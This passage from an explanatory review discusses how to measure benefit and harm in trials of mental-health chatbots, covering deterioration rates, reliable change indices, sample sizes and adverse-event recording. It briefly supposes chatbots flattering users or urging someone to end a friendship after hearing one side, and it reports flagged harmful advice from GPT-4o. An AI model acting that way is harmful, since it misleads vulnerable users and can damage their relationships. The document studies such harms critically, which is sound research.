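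The study also doesn't establish that safety training was the cause, although its title suggests this. That would require comparing the same model with and without the training. Qwen and Gemini did badly in exposure therapy but well in CBT, although Suhas and colleagues write that the same models failed in both treatments. The models date from early 2026 or before, and two of them are small, so the best current models may do better.

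Following a treatment's instructions is only indirect evidence of benefit. Because nobody has shown which techniques cause recovery, a chatbot could deliver all of them correctly and still not help. Many chatbots don't attempt a particular treatment. Suhas and colleagues cite a review of 132 studies that found most applications offered general emotional support or counselling.

### Trials that could separate warmth from technique

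Cuijpers and colleagues suggest an experiment in which some therapists deliberately strengthen the alliance while others keep it steady. The experiment is ethically awkward, and a therapist who tries to be less warm may also teach the techniques less well. Chatbots make it easier, because researchers can change the tone while keeping the exercises the same.

For example, researchers could randomly assign people to four versions of one chatbot. Two would have a warm tone and two a plain but polite one. In each pair, one would guide people through CBT exercises and the other would only hold a supportive conversation. The average falls in PHQ-9 scores after eight weeks might look like this:

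| | Plain tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| CBT exercises | 4.5 | 5.5 |

In these invented results, warmth adds 1 point and the exercises add 1.5 points, each with or without the other, so both would matter, as Cuijpers and colleagues expect. If warmth helped only people who had the exercises, it might work by getting them to practise more.

The effect of warmth here is about what we would expect if a warm tone raised alliance by 0.6 standard deviations and the correlation between alliance and outcomes in human therapy were entirely causal. With a standard deviation of 6 points, a trial would need about 1,130 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. Testing whether warmth works differently with and without exercises would take roughly four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size. These trials are large for psychotherapy,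 but a company with millions of users could recruit enough people.

The researchers would have to check that the warm versions raised alliance and that every version with exercises taught them equally well. They would also need to separate warmth from flattery. A warm chatbot can say it understands why someone is angry with her brother and still ask whether she was fair to him. If it also takes her side, the trial tests flattery as well as warmth.

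A different trial could test whether people need to believe they are talking to a person. Hlynsson and colleagues tried this with written feedback, but many participants didn't believe what they were told. Deceiving distressed people is also hard to justify. It would be more honest to tell everyone that their partner might be a therapist or an AI, randomly assign them to one or the other, and then tell a random half of each group which one they have.

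If learning that the partner was an AI reduced alliance scores but not symptom improvement, the scores would be a poor guide to benefit. If it reduced both, believing the partner was human would probably be part of what helps. If it reduced neither, that would support the idea that people can benefit from a bond with something they know is software. None of these results would settle whether it matters that the chatbot doesn't care about the user. Someone may value being cared about for its own sake, even if her PHQ-9 score would fall just as much without it.

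## Counting the people who get worse

Bergin noticed that averages can hide harm because the treated patients' scores were more spread out than the others. But the spread doesn't always give harm away. Suppose one chatbot improves everyone's PHQ-9 score by 3 points, while another improves 90 people out of 100 by 4 points and makes the other 10 worse by 6. The second chatbot's average is the same:

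(90 × 4 − 10 × 6) / 100 = 3.

Moods rise and fall for many reasons, so changes over two months might have a standard deviation of 6 points even without a chatbot. The second chatbot would raise that to about 6.7, a difference that a trial with 100 people per group would probably miss.

Researchers need to count the people who deteriorate, meaning those whose scores get reliably worse between the start and a later measurement, whatever the cause. They first have to decide how much worse a score must get to qualify as deterioration.

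### When a worse score is a real change

Someone who fills in the PHQ-9 on Monday and again on Wednesday might score 11 and then 13 without being any more depressed. They may have remembered the past fortnight slightly differently, or hesitated between two answers. In 1991 the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed the reliable change index to distinguish this kind of measurement error from real change. *suddengains*, a paper about software for detecting abrupt improvements during therapy, gives their formulas.

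The calculation starts with the questionnaire's reliability, a number from 0 to 1. A reliability of 0.84 means that 84% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between people and 16% from error. If the standard deviation of the scores is 5, the typical error in a single score is

5 × √(1 − 0.84) = 5 × 0.4 = 2 points.

A change involves two scores, each with its own error. Sometimes these errors cancel out and sometimes they add up, and the typical error in the difference is √2 times the error in one score:

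√2 × 2 ≈ 2.83 points.

If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of people whose depression hasn't changed will have two scores that differ by less than

1.96 × 2.83 ≈ 5.5 points.

PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so a rise must be at least 6 points to count as deterioration, as when someone goes from 12 to 19. Someone who goes from 12 to 16 may well feel worse, but a 4-point rise isn't enough to establish it. The British National Health Service uses the same 6-point rule in its talking therapies programme, according to *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*.

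The other 5% of unchanged people fall outside these limits by chance. Among 1,000 people whose depression stays the same, about 25 will seem to have deteriorated and another 25 to have improved. A trial with 100 people per group would typically have two or three false cases of deterioration in each group.

Other people will actually get worse, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The figure of 0.84 comes from patients who answered the PHQ-9 twice within about two days, so it accounts for measurement error but not for ordinary changes in how people feel over two months, as some lose jobs or fall out with their families.

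The threshold also depends on how much participants' scores vary. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* used the same reliability, but the standard deviation in its sample was 4, which gave a threshold of 4.4 points. Someone whose score rose from 10 to 15 would count as deteriorated in that trial but not under the NHS rule.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of reliability to use, as *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a questionnaire for stroke patients, points out. Some use the agreement between scores on two occasions. Others use internal consistency, which is how well the answers to different questions agree on one occasion. This misses anything that shifts the whole score from one day to the next. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a small trial,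 used an internal consistency of 0.92 to calculate a GAD-7 threshold of 3.7 points. Bischoff and colleagues used a threshold of 6. More of the same people will count as having deteriorated under the lower threshold, so researchers should choose theirs before they see the data.

A simpler method is to count people who cross a clinical threshold, such as a score of 10 on the PHQ-9. This makes sense if the concern is that a chatbot might make healthy people ill. But it counts someone who goes from 9 to 10, a change well within measurement error, and misses someone who goes from 12 to 20, because they were already above the threshold. In a trial that admits only people who score 10 or more, it can't count anyone as getting worse, because everyone starts at or above the threshold.

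The reliable change index cannot detect deterioration in the most severely depressed participants. A PHQ-9 score must rise by 6 points to count as deterioration, but the scale stops at 27, so anyone who starts at 22 or above cannot reach that threshold, however much worse they get.

A person's total symptom score can also fall even though they have started thinking about suicide, if they are sleeping and eating better. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* therefore separately counted any rise of at least 1 point on the PHQ-9's question about self-harm. This threshold makes no allowance for measurement error and will produce false alarms, but missing a real case would be much worse.

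Comparing only the first and last scores misses people who got worse and then recovered. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a trial with depressed adolescents, one participant deteriorated significantly during treatment and the researchers directed them to standard care, but nobody counted as deteriorated by the final questionnaire. The comparison can also count someone as worse because of a terrible final week, even if they did well for the two months before it. *The Duration-Adjusted Reliable Change Index* proposes a version of the reliable change index that accounts for how long a change lasts. This version requires frequent measurements, which a chatbot can collect more cheaply than a clinic.

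### How often people get worse in therapy

*Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (2018) combined 18 randomised trials that compared psychotherapy with a control group and reported how many people in each group had deteriorated. The risk of deterioration was 61% lower with therapy (risk ratio 0.39, confidence interval 0.27 to 0.57), or one fewer case for every 20 people treated. In the typical trial, 4% of therapy patients still got worse, and in some trials more than 10% did.

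Only these 18 trials, 6% of those that had compared therapy for depression with a control group, reported deterioration rates. Trial researchers may be more willing to publish the count when it makes their therapy look good, in which case therapy's true advantage would be smaller. The trials also defined deterioration differently, so the researchers who combined them couldn't calculate an overall rate. They could still combine the ratios between groups because each trial applied one definition to both of its groups.

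Ebert, Donkin and colleagues (2016), in *Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?*, avoided both problems by collecting the original data on all 2,079 participants in 18 trials, some not yet published. Participants worked through an online self-help programme for 4 to 13 weeks, with support from a therapist or coach. The researchers then applied the reliable change index to everyone, counting people as worse if their score rose by about 7.6 or 7.7 points, depending on which of two depression questionnaires the trial had used.

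By the end of the programmes, 3.4% of the people in them had deteriorated, compared with 7.6% of the comparison groups (risk ratio 0.47, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.75). These percentages imply one fewer case of deterioration for every 24 people treated, although the paper's own estimate is one for every 43. Either way, the programmes seem to have kept more people from getting worse than they harmed.

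It is less clear whether this protection lasts. Only four comparisons, with 594 people, included a follow-up after six months or more. By then, 6.0% of the treated people and 5.3% of the others had deteriorated. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 2.87, so the programmes might have halved the long-term risk or more than doubled it.

Chatbots are more like programmes that people use alone. In *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018) collected individual data from 13 trials of such programmes, with 3,805 people who had symptoms of depression. They found that 5.8% deteriorated with the programme and 9.1% without it. On average, then, these programmes also reduced the number of people who got worse, though critics had good reason to worry that nobody is there to notice when a user misunderstands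 an exercise or loses hope.

Evidence from online courses applies only indirectly to chatbots, because a course gives everyone much the same material and its developers can check every page beforehand. A generative chatbot writes something new for each user, and it may agree with whatever a despairing person says about themselves.

### Why a rate needs a comparison group

Many studies report deterioration rates only for the people who were treated. *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults* found an average deterioration rate of 2.9%, though fewer than half of the studies it reviewed reported one. In *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service*, depression got worse in 11 of the 289 people who returned the final questionnaire.

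| | Got worse with the programme | Got worse without it |
|---|---|---|
| Guided self-help (Ebert and colleagues) | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Self-guided therapy (Karyotaki and colleagues) | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Internet therapy in routine care | 2.9% | Not measured |
| GET.ON | 3.8% | Not measured |

The first column alone doesn't show which treatment is safest. Self-guided therapy has the highest rate of deterioration, but its rate was lower than its comparison group's. Routine care has the lowest rate, 2.9%, but we don't know how many of those patients would have deteriorated without treatment. If only 1% would have, then 2.9% would be alarming.

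Deterioration rates also depend on how people are doing when they join a trial. Those who join at a low point tend to improve whatever happens, so few of them deteriorate. A healthy volunteer who starts with a score of 2 can get worse across almost the whole scale. Ebert and colleagues cite rates from 3% to 14% in studies of psychotherapy without a control group, but we can't tell from these how many patients the therapy harmed.

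With a randomised comparison group, a higher rate among treated people is good evidence that the treatment makes some of them worse. A lower rate, however, doesn't show that it harms nobody. Suppose that 91 of every 1,000 people would deteriorate without a certain programme. The programme protects 50 of them but harms 17 others who would have been fine. The number who deteriorate is then

91 − 50 + 17 = 58.

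Karyotaki and colleagues found exactly these rates, 9.1% and 5.8%. Their results are equally compatible with a programme that harmed no one.

A lower rate of deterioration may not be evidence of benefit separate from the average improvement. Suppose changes in PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and follow a bell curve, and that people without treatment improve by 2 points on average. About 9.1% of them will get worse by 6 points or more. If a programme makes every person 2 points better off than they would have been, that share falls to about 4.8%. This large drop is the same 2-point benefit counted in a different way. Researchers looking for hidden harm should therefore check whether more people deteriorated than they would expect from the average improvement.

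Researchers can also look for groups of people who do badly. Ebert and colleagues compared participants by sex, age, education, severity of depression and other characteristics. The one worrying result was among people with little education, of whom 10.2% deteriorated with the programme and 6.3% without it. Among the rest, the programme more than halved the rate. Perhaps some people with little education found the written material hard to follow and blamed themselves.

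But the result could easily be due to chance. The comparison of 10.2% with 6.3% is not statistically significant on its own (the confidence interval for the ratio is 0.53 to 5.61). The difference between the two education groups is significant (p = 0.03), but it was one of 12 such tests, which if independent have a 46% chance of at least one false positive. Karyotaki and colleagues also tested several social and clinical characteristics, and none clearly predicted deterioration. Chatbots also rely on reading and writing, so trials of them should still check whether deterioration differs by education.

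The kind of comparison group matters here as well. Most of the trials that Ebert and colleagues combined used waiting lists, which may keep people from improving. In the four comparisons where the other group got something more active, such as an online discussion group, the rates were 3.5% and 5.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### People who leave before the last questionnaire

Dropout can hide deterioration just as it can inflate an average improvement. Suppose 100 people get a chatbot and 80 complete the final questionnaire, 4 of whom have deteriorated. The researchers report a rate of 5%. If the 20 who dropped out deteriorated at four times that rate, another 4 people got worse and the true rate is 8%. The true rate could be as low as 4% if none of the 20 got worse, or as high as 24% if all of them did.

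In the trial with adolescents, for example, no participant was found to have deteriorated by the final questionnaire, but four people in the treatment group never completed it. If all four had got worse, the deterioration rate would have been 11%.

*Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic* counted people with missing scores as unchanged. By this count, one person in each group had become reliably more depressed. But six people were missing from the treatment group and three from the comparison group. If all of them had also become reliably more depressed, the counts would be seven and four. Treating missing people as unchanged favours whichever group lost more people who had got worse.

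Ebert and colleagues estimated the missing scores from what they knew about each person, such as age, sex and depression at the start. This is better than ignoring people who dropped out, but it will understate deterioration if people left because they felt worse. The best remedy is to lose fewer people, for instance by paying participants to answer the last questionnaire even if they have stopped using the chatbot. Researchers can also report the most optimistic and pessimistic counts alongside their main estimate.

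### The AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an AI Security Institute trial that avoided most of these problems. The researchers recruited a broadly representative sample of UK adults online in July 2025. After excluding seven people who seemed to be using AI to write their messages, they had 2,302 participants.

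Participants chose to answer questions about their health, career or relationships, such as whether they often had trouble sleeping or felt insecure in their job. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, participants discussed a personal problem, and the model's instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for specific and practical advice, and included the participant's personal details (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). In the ninth, the comparison group talked to the same model about a hobby or interest.

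A second AI model screened GPT-4o's replies before participants saw them, and the system replaced any that it flagged as harmful. When the researchers later read the flagged replies, they judged that 0.09% of all replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the screening, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these replies. Instructions that stressed safety made no clear difference to this rate.

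Two to three weeks later, 2,190 people (95%) came back, so dropout is much less of a worry than in most trials. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice, so if much of it had been bad, it could have done real damage.

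Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about a hobby, by 0.09 on a score that combined many questionnaires about mood and health. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. If the score has a standard deviation of about 1, as such scores usually do, the trial rules out all but very small average effects.

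Luettgau and colleagues also counted the people who got worse on the PHQ-2 and GAD-2, which consist of the first two questions of the longer questionnaires and are each scored from 0 to 6. They counted everyone who crossed the clinical threshold of 3, and separately everyone whose score rose by at least 2 points. A 2-point rise is small, because changing one answer from "not at all" to "more than half the days" is enough to produce it.

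About 6 to 8% of participants got worse in every condition, including the hobby group. Statistical models with a single rate for all nine conditions fitted the data about as well as models with a separate rate for each, or better. At 7%, roughly 150 people got worse on a given measure. If the trial had included only the advice conversations, a newspaper could have reported that one person in 14 became more depressed after talking to ChatGPT. Most of this was probably ordinary variation, since the hobby group got worse at a similar rate.

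It doesn't show that advice made nobody worse, because the hobby group was small. If the nine groups were equal, each had

2,302 / 9 ≈ 256 people.

The paper's supplement supports this. It puts 2,046 people in the eight advice groups, which leaves 256 for the hobby group. If 95% of each returned, the follow-up compared about 1,946 people with about 243. Suppose 7% got worse in both. The standard error of the difference is then

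√(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/1946 + 1/243)) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times as far in each direction, or about 3.4 points. So the trial can't exclude the possibility that advice causes an extra 3 people in every 100 to get worse, nor that it protects as many. An increase from 7% to 10% would be a serious harm in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Comparing the hobby group with only one of the advice groups gives an even wider margin, of about 4.5 points.

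Luettgau and colleagues conclude that discussing personal advice with AI was neither beneficial nor harmful to wellbeing in the long term. This is a fair reading of the results for average wellbeing over two to three weeks, but it's too strong for deterioration, since the trial could easily have missed a moderate increase in the number of people who got worse. The researchers say they didn't formally calculate how many participants they needed.

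The hobby group also spent 20 minutes with GPT-4o, so the trial tests the effect of discussing problems with a chatbot but can't show the effect of talking to one in general. A group that only filled in the questionnaires would have shown that. Luettgau and colleagues stress that one screened conversation with a member of the public is very different from months of nightly conversations between an unscreened chatbot and someone in crisis.

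### The Ash pilot

Ash is a purpose-built chatbot from Slingshot AI. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, tested it on 299 American adults who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7. The latest version of the paper reports up to a year of follow-up. The study had no comparison group.

Participants who answered after six weeks had an average PHQ-9 score of 10.8, compared with 15.5 for the whole group at the start. But when the researchers sorted participants by how their symptoms, activity and social contact changed over ten weeks, 57% fell into a group they called non-responders.

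After six weeks, 5 of 217 people (2.3%) had deteriorated on the PHQ-9 and 4 of 217 (1.8%) on the GAD-7. Hull and colleagues write that these rates are far below those published for waiting lists. The low rates are encouraging, and a rate of 15% would have been a clear warning. But they can't show that Ash protects people from getting worse, or even that it harms fewer people than it helps.

One reason is that Ash's users differed from the people on those waiting lists. The pilot excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, a psychotic disorder or severe addiction. It recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms, and about a third of the participants were taking psychiatric medication. Without a randomised comparison group, nobody knows what proportion of them would have deteriorated anyway, and it might have been 8% or 2%.

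The pilot also included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire. Someone who tried Ash, felt much worse and deleted it within days would not be among the 299. A proper waiting-list trial would count such people from the moment they were randomly assigned.

Another 82 of the 299 are missing from the six-week figures. If one in ten of them had got worse on the PHQ-9, the rate would be

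(5 + 8) / 299 ≈ 4.3%,

nearly twice the reported one. If all of them had, it would be 29%. Hull and colleagues found no sign that people who skipped questionnaires had been more depressed or anxious than the rest when last measured, which makes the extreme case unlikely. But this can't reveal what happened to them afterwards.

Five cases would be too few for a precise estimate even if no one's data were missing. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 217 is about 0.8% to 5.3%, and its upper end is close to the 5.8% that Karyotaki and colleagues found for self-guided programmes. Published waiting-list rates also depend on each trial's questionnaire, threshold and length.

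Hull and colleagues acknowledge that without a control group they can't tell how much of the average improvement was due to Ash. The same is true of the low deterioration rate. All five researchers have ties to Slingshot: three are current or former employees, one holds shares as an adviser, and one received a research grant.

### How many people a trial needs

Deterioration is uncommon, so trials that are large enough to measure an average improvement are usually far too small to compare how many people got worse. Suppose 5% of the comparison group deteriorates, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8% with the chatbot. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

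(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,060.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle part measures how much the two rates vary by chance. The last part is the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Comparison group | Chatbot group | People needed per group |
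|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 8% | 1,060 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,200 |

These figures assume that everyone answers the final questionnaire. If 20% don't, a trial that needs 1,060 people per group has to recruit 1,325, or 2,650 in total. By comparison, 63 people per group are enough to detect an average improvement with an effect size of 0.5.

The best-known chatbot trials fall well short of this. Therabot's trial had about 105 people per group. If 5% of the waiting list had deteriorated, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the chatbot had raised the rate to about 17%. The Kai trial, with roughly 330 students per group, would have had the same chance of detecting a rise to about 11%. A finding of "no significant difference in deterioration" in either trial would therefore be very weak evidence of safety.

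A company that wants to show its chatbot is no worse than the alternative should set a margin in advance, as in a non-inferiority trial. If 5% deteriorate in both groups and the company wants to rule out an increase of 3 percentage points, it needs about 830 people per group. This is fewer than 1,060 mainly because the rates vary less by chance when both are 5%. For a chatbot with little proven benefit, it's hard to see why 3 extra people in 100 would be an acceptable margin.

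Researchers can also measure harm more precisely without recruiting more people. The AI Security Institute's trial spread its 2,190 participants over nine groups because it was designed mainly to test which instructions made people follow advice. Splitting them evenly into two groups, one discussing problems and the other hobbies, would have put 1,095 in each. That is enough to distinguish a 5% rate of getting worse from an 8% rate, and it would have narrowed the margin of error around the difference from 3.4 percentage points to about 2.1.

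Few university laboratories can recruit 2,000 people for a two-month trial, but researchers can combine smaller trials, as Ebert and colleagues did. Four trials of the same chatbot with 265 people per group would together have 1,060 per group. Every trial has to publish each participant's scores at the start and end, including those of people who stopped using the chatbot, so that researchers can apply the same threshold to all of them.

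## Defining and recording adverse events

A woman's PHQ-9 score can fall by 8 points in the same month she loses her oldest friend. If a trial measures only symptom scores, she will count as improved. To find harms like hers, researchers have to record adverse events, whether or not the intervention caused them.

Before the trial, researchers define what counts as an adverse event. During it, they ask participants about events, grade the severity of each one and judge what caused it. Afterwards, they report the results for each group. A careless choice at any of these steps can lead them to seriously underestimate or overestimate a chatbot's harms.

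### Linden's scheme

Psychotherapy researchers have no generally accepted definition of a side effect, but several research groups use a scheme that the psychiatrist Michael Linden proposed in 2013. As Schermuly-Haupt, Linden and Rush explain in *Unwanted Events and Side Effects in Cognitive Behavior Therapy* (2018), researchers answer three questions in a fixed order:

1. Did something unwanted happen alongside the treatment? If so, it is an unwanted event, which is another name for an adverse event.
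2. Did the treatment cause it? If so, it is also an adverse reaction.
3. Was the treatment correct? If so, the adverse reaction is a side effect. If not, it is a malpractice effect.

Suppose a woman complains to a chatbot that her friend keeps cancelling plans, then ends the friendship that night. The loss is an unwanted event, and researchers should record it before judging its cause. If she had already decided to end the friendship and used the chatbot only to word the message, the loss is probably not an adverse reaction.

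If the conversation did lead to the loss, how the loss is classified depends on what the chatbot wrote. If it asked what she valued in the friendship and whether she had told her friend that she was hurt, and she thought it over and decided to leave, the loss would be a side effect of a reasonable conversation. If it called the friend toxic after hearing one side and urged her to cut contact, the loss would be a malpractice effect.

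This last judgement is harder to make about chatbots than about therapists, who have professional standards and often a supervisor. There is no agreed standard for how a general-purpose assistant should advise someone about a friendship, so researchers have to write their own before the trial. For example, they might decide that a chatbot shouldn't recommend ending a relationship based on one person's account unless that person may be in danger. They should also use the word "malpractice" carefully, because the fault lies with the company that built the chatbot, not with the software.

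It can also be unclear whether an event was unwanted. Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues describe a 27-year-old woman who left her boyfriend after discussing in therapy the disadvantages of an exploitative relationship. She was very sad but hoped it would prove worthwhile. Another woman ended her relationship with her mother, which she had wanted to do since starting therapy. The researchers counted both as side effects, though they acknowledge that patients may see a break-up as a benefit. It seems best to record such events along with the person's opinion of them, because researchers can't recover unrecorded events later.

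### Asking everyone

The same study shows how much researchers miss if they wait for people to mention problems. In it, 100 CBT therapists each discussed one current patient. When the interviewer asked whether they knew of any unwanted events or side effects, 74% said they knew of none. The interviewer then went through a checklist of 17 kinds of event, such as new symptoms, strained family relationships and problems at work, and the therapists reported 372 events in 98 of the 100 patients.

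| What the researchers count | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Events the therapist mentioned unprompted | 26% |
| Any event on the checklist | 98% |
| Events at least "rather related" to therapy | 63% |
| Events "definitely related" to therapy | 43% |

All four figures describe the same patients, so a rate of adverse events means very little unless we know how the events were recorded. A checklist brings in many minor complaints. About two-thirds of the 372 events were mild or moderate, but the rest were severe or worse, and most of the therapists had not thought of any event until the interviewer prompted them.

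Passive recording, in which researchers wait for reports, probably works even less well for chatbots. A user has to realise that something is worth reporting, find out whom to tell and make the effort to tell them. Someone who felt awful after a conversation and deleted the app is unlikely to write to the researchers.

Some trials scan users' messages for signs of danger. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study, 8% of participants set off at least one automated alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and found that none needed a phone call. Scanning can reveal an emergency within minutes, but it only picks up what people type, and the woman who ended her friendship may never mention it to the chatbot again.

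Active recording means asking every participant the same questions at set times. Researchers need to do this in the comparison group too. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people in each group have an adverse event, that a questionnaire picks up 90% of these events and that passive recording picks up 25%. If only the chatbot group gets the questionnaire, the researchers will find

20 × 0.90 = 18 people with events in the chatbot group and 20 × 0.25 = 5 in the comparison group.

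The chatbot will appear to more than triple the risk although it has no effect. Reading chat logs creates the same bias, since people on a waiting list have no logs to read. Researchers can still use the logs to protect participants and investigate an event, but they should compare the groups only on information they collected from both.

Active recording involves asking people about harm, which may lead them to expect it and so to notice or even experience more of it. *No pain, no gain revisited* mentions this concern, and its questionnaire therefore asks about good experiences as well as bad ones. Researchers disagree about how large the problem is. If both groups answer the same questions, the number of harms recorded should rise in both, with little effect on the difference between them.

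### Two questionnaires for negative effects

Researchers can take some of their questions from the Negative Effects Questionnaire, which has 32 statements about problems during treatment, including worse symptoms, poor-quality treatment, dependence, stigma, hopelessness and a sense of failure. For each problem, people answer whether they experienced it, how badly it affected them (from 0, not at all, to 4, extremely) and whether it was probably caused by the treatment or by other circumstances.

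Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, tested a longer draft of the questionnaire on 653 people and kept 32 of its statements. They analysed only the effects that people blamed on their treatment.

| Statement | Share of people |
|---|---|
| "Unpleasant memories resurfaced" | 38.4% |
| "I experienced more anxiety" | 37.2% |
| "I did not always understand my treatment" | 31.7% |
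| "I felt that the quality of the treatment was poor" | 17.3% |
| "I think that I have developed a dependency on my treatment" | 11.3% |

These rates are probably too high for patients in general. Of the 653 people, 464 came to the study through a newspaper article or a radio programme about the negative effects of therapy, which would have appealed to people who had experienced such effects. The other 189 had used a smartphone self-help programme for social anxiety.

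The answers also show why researchers shouldn't rely on people's own ratings of impact. Almost 15% reported thoughts that it would be better not to exist and that they should take their own life. They rated the impact of this at 1.11 on average, the lowest of all 32 statements. Whatever the reason, a trial should follow up with everyone who reports such thoughts, even if they say the thoughts hardly affected them.

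The Inventory for the Assessment of Negative Effects of Psychotherapy has 21 statements. Fifteen are about possible side effects in a person's life, such as "Relationships with my friends have worsened", and six are about a therapist's misconduct. For many of the fifteen, people can answer that things got worse, stayed the same or got better, so the questionnaire also records benefits. They then say whether therapy or something else was responsible.

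In *Frequencies and Predictors of Negative Effects in Routine Inpatient and Outpatient Psychotherapy*, Gerke, Meyrose and colleagues (2020) gave it to two groups of German patients.

| Blamed on therapy or the therapist | 197 outpatients | 118 inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| At least one side effect | 15.2% | 37.3% |
| Worse relationships with friends | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Feeling addicted to the therapist | 0.5% | 12.7% |
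| At least one case of malpractice or unethical behaviour | 7.1% | 28.8% |

Inpatient treatment may have more side effects, but the inpatients also answered sooner, on average nine months after treatment, compared with almost four years for the outpatients. Outpatients whose therapy had ended longer ago reported fewer side effects, perhaps because they had forgotten them or no longer thought them important. Researchers who want a complete count in a chatbot trial should ask participants about side effects every week or two.

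The scoring rule can also leave events out of the count. Following Linden's definition, Gerke and colleagues counted side effects only in people who reported no malpractice. If a chatbot user felt ridiculed by the chatbot and also fell out with her friends, the falling-out would not be counted as a side effect. It is safer to publish the total number of events first and the classification afterwards.

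The share of patients with at least one negative experience varies widely between studies, and *No pain, no gain revisited* cites figures from 22% to 93%. It also cites a review of eight questionnaires that found no agreement on which areas of life matter most. Some of the variation comes from differences between patients, but a questionnaire that lists many minor complaints will also produce a higher rate than one that lists only a few serious ones.

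The wording is easy to adapt for chatbots. The trial *School-based social skills group training (SKOLKONTAKT™)* used the Negative Effects Questionnaire with "group trainer" in place of "therapist". *GET.ON Mood Enhancer*, the plan for a trial of online self-help, adapted the other questionnaire and added a scale of attitudes towards seeking professional help, in case the programme put people off seeking it. But rewording is not enough, because both questionnaires omit some of the things that can go wrong with a chatbot, such as the sudden disappearance of a companion app.

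### Grading severity and judging cause

Linden's scale grades severity from 1 (mild, with no negative consequences) to 5 (extremely severe). A grade 3 (severe) event needs countermeasures, and a grade 4 (very severe) event has lasting consequences. The quarrel might be a 2 if the two friends make up within a week, but a 4 if they never speak again, so researchers should return to unresolved events before the trial ends.

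Drug researchers also distinguish severe events from serious ones. A serious adverse event is, roughly, one that kills someone, endangers their life, puts them in hospital or leaves them with a lasting disability. A panic attack can be severe without being serious. *Adverse effects of psychotherapy*, the plan for a review of trials, defines serious events as those that require some form of intensive treatment, and recommends dealing with them whatever the cause. A trial therefore has to help a suicidal participant without waiting to establish whether the chatbot was responsible.

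Linden's scale rates causation from 1 (definitely unrelated) to 5 (definitely related). Raters can consider whether the event followed soon after a relevant conversation, what the chat log contains and what else was happening in the person's life. In a drug trial, doctors can sometimes stop the drug and see whether a symptom such as a rash goes away. This rarely works for social events, because deleting the app doesn't restore a lost friendship.

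Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues compared the therapists' ratings with the interviewer's. Agreement was 0.84 for cause and 0.68 for severity, where 1 is perfect. This is fairly good, but the interviewer had heard only the therapist's account of each event, so both could easily have made the same mistake. Chatbot studies would be better with two raters who don't work for the developer and who see the chat log as well as the user's answers.

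Users can also be wrong about what caused a harm. If a chatbot has persuaded someone that her friend was toxic, she will probably blame the friend. In *Few negative effects of psychotherapy in a psychiatric day hospital*, 19% of patients reported getting worse, and 60% of these blamed only circumstances outside therapy. They may have been right, but we can't tell from treated patients' answers alone.

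A randomised comparison can show an effect that nobody recognises in their own case. Suppose a trial has 1,000 people in each group, and 60 people in the chatbot group lose a close friend, compared with 40 in the comparison group. Only 5 of the 60 blame the chatbot. The difference between the groups is

60 − 40 = 20 people,

with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 39. The best estimate is that the chatbot cost 20 people a friend, four times as many as blamed it. A trial that reported only the events users attributed to the chatbot would have missed most of the harm.

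The group comparison can't show which 20 people were affected, and it is of little use for events that happen to only one or two participants, so researchers have to judge those events case by case. They should use both methods, and publish every event in both groups regardless of what anyone thought caused it.

### Distress in treatment that works

Some therapists object that this approach treats ordinary parts of therapy as harm. A man with a fear of dogs will be frightened when he first stands next to one, and a woman who talks about her father's death may cry all evening. If researchers record these reactions as adverse events, good therapy could appear more harmful than a pleasant conversation that has no effect.

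Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues reply that distress is a burden even when it is necessary. They compare it to breast cancer surgery. Removing the whole breast was once unavoidable but never desirable, and surgeons later developed operations that spared the breast. Likewise, if another treatment cured phobias equally well without frightening people, it would be wrong to keep frightening them. Therapists are more likely to look for such a treatment if they count the fear as a burden.

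This is a good reason to record distress, but not to give a bad evening the same weight as a lost job. Of the 57 side effects in the study, 63% lasted only hours or days and about 9% looked likely to be permanent, a difference that a single total would hide.

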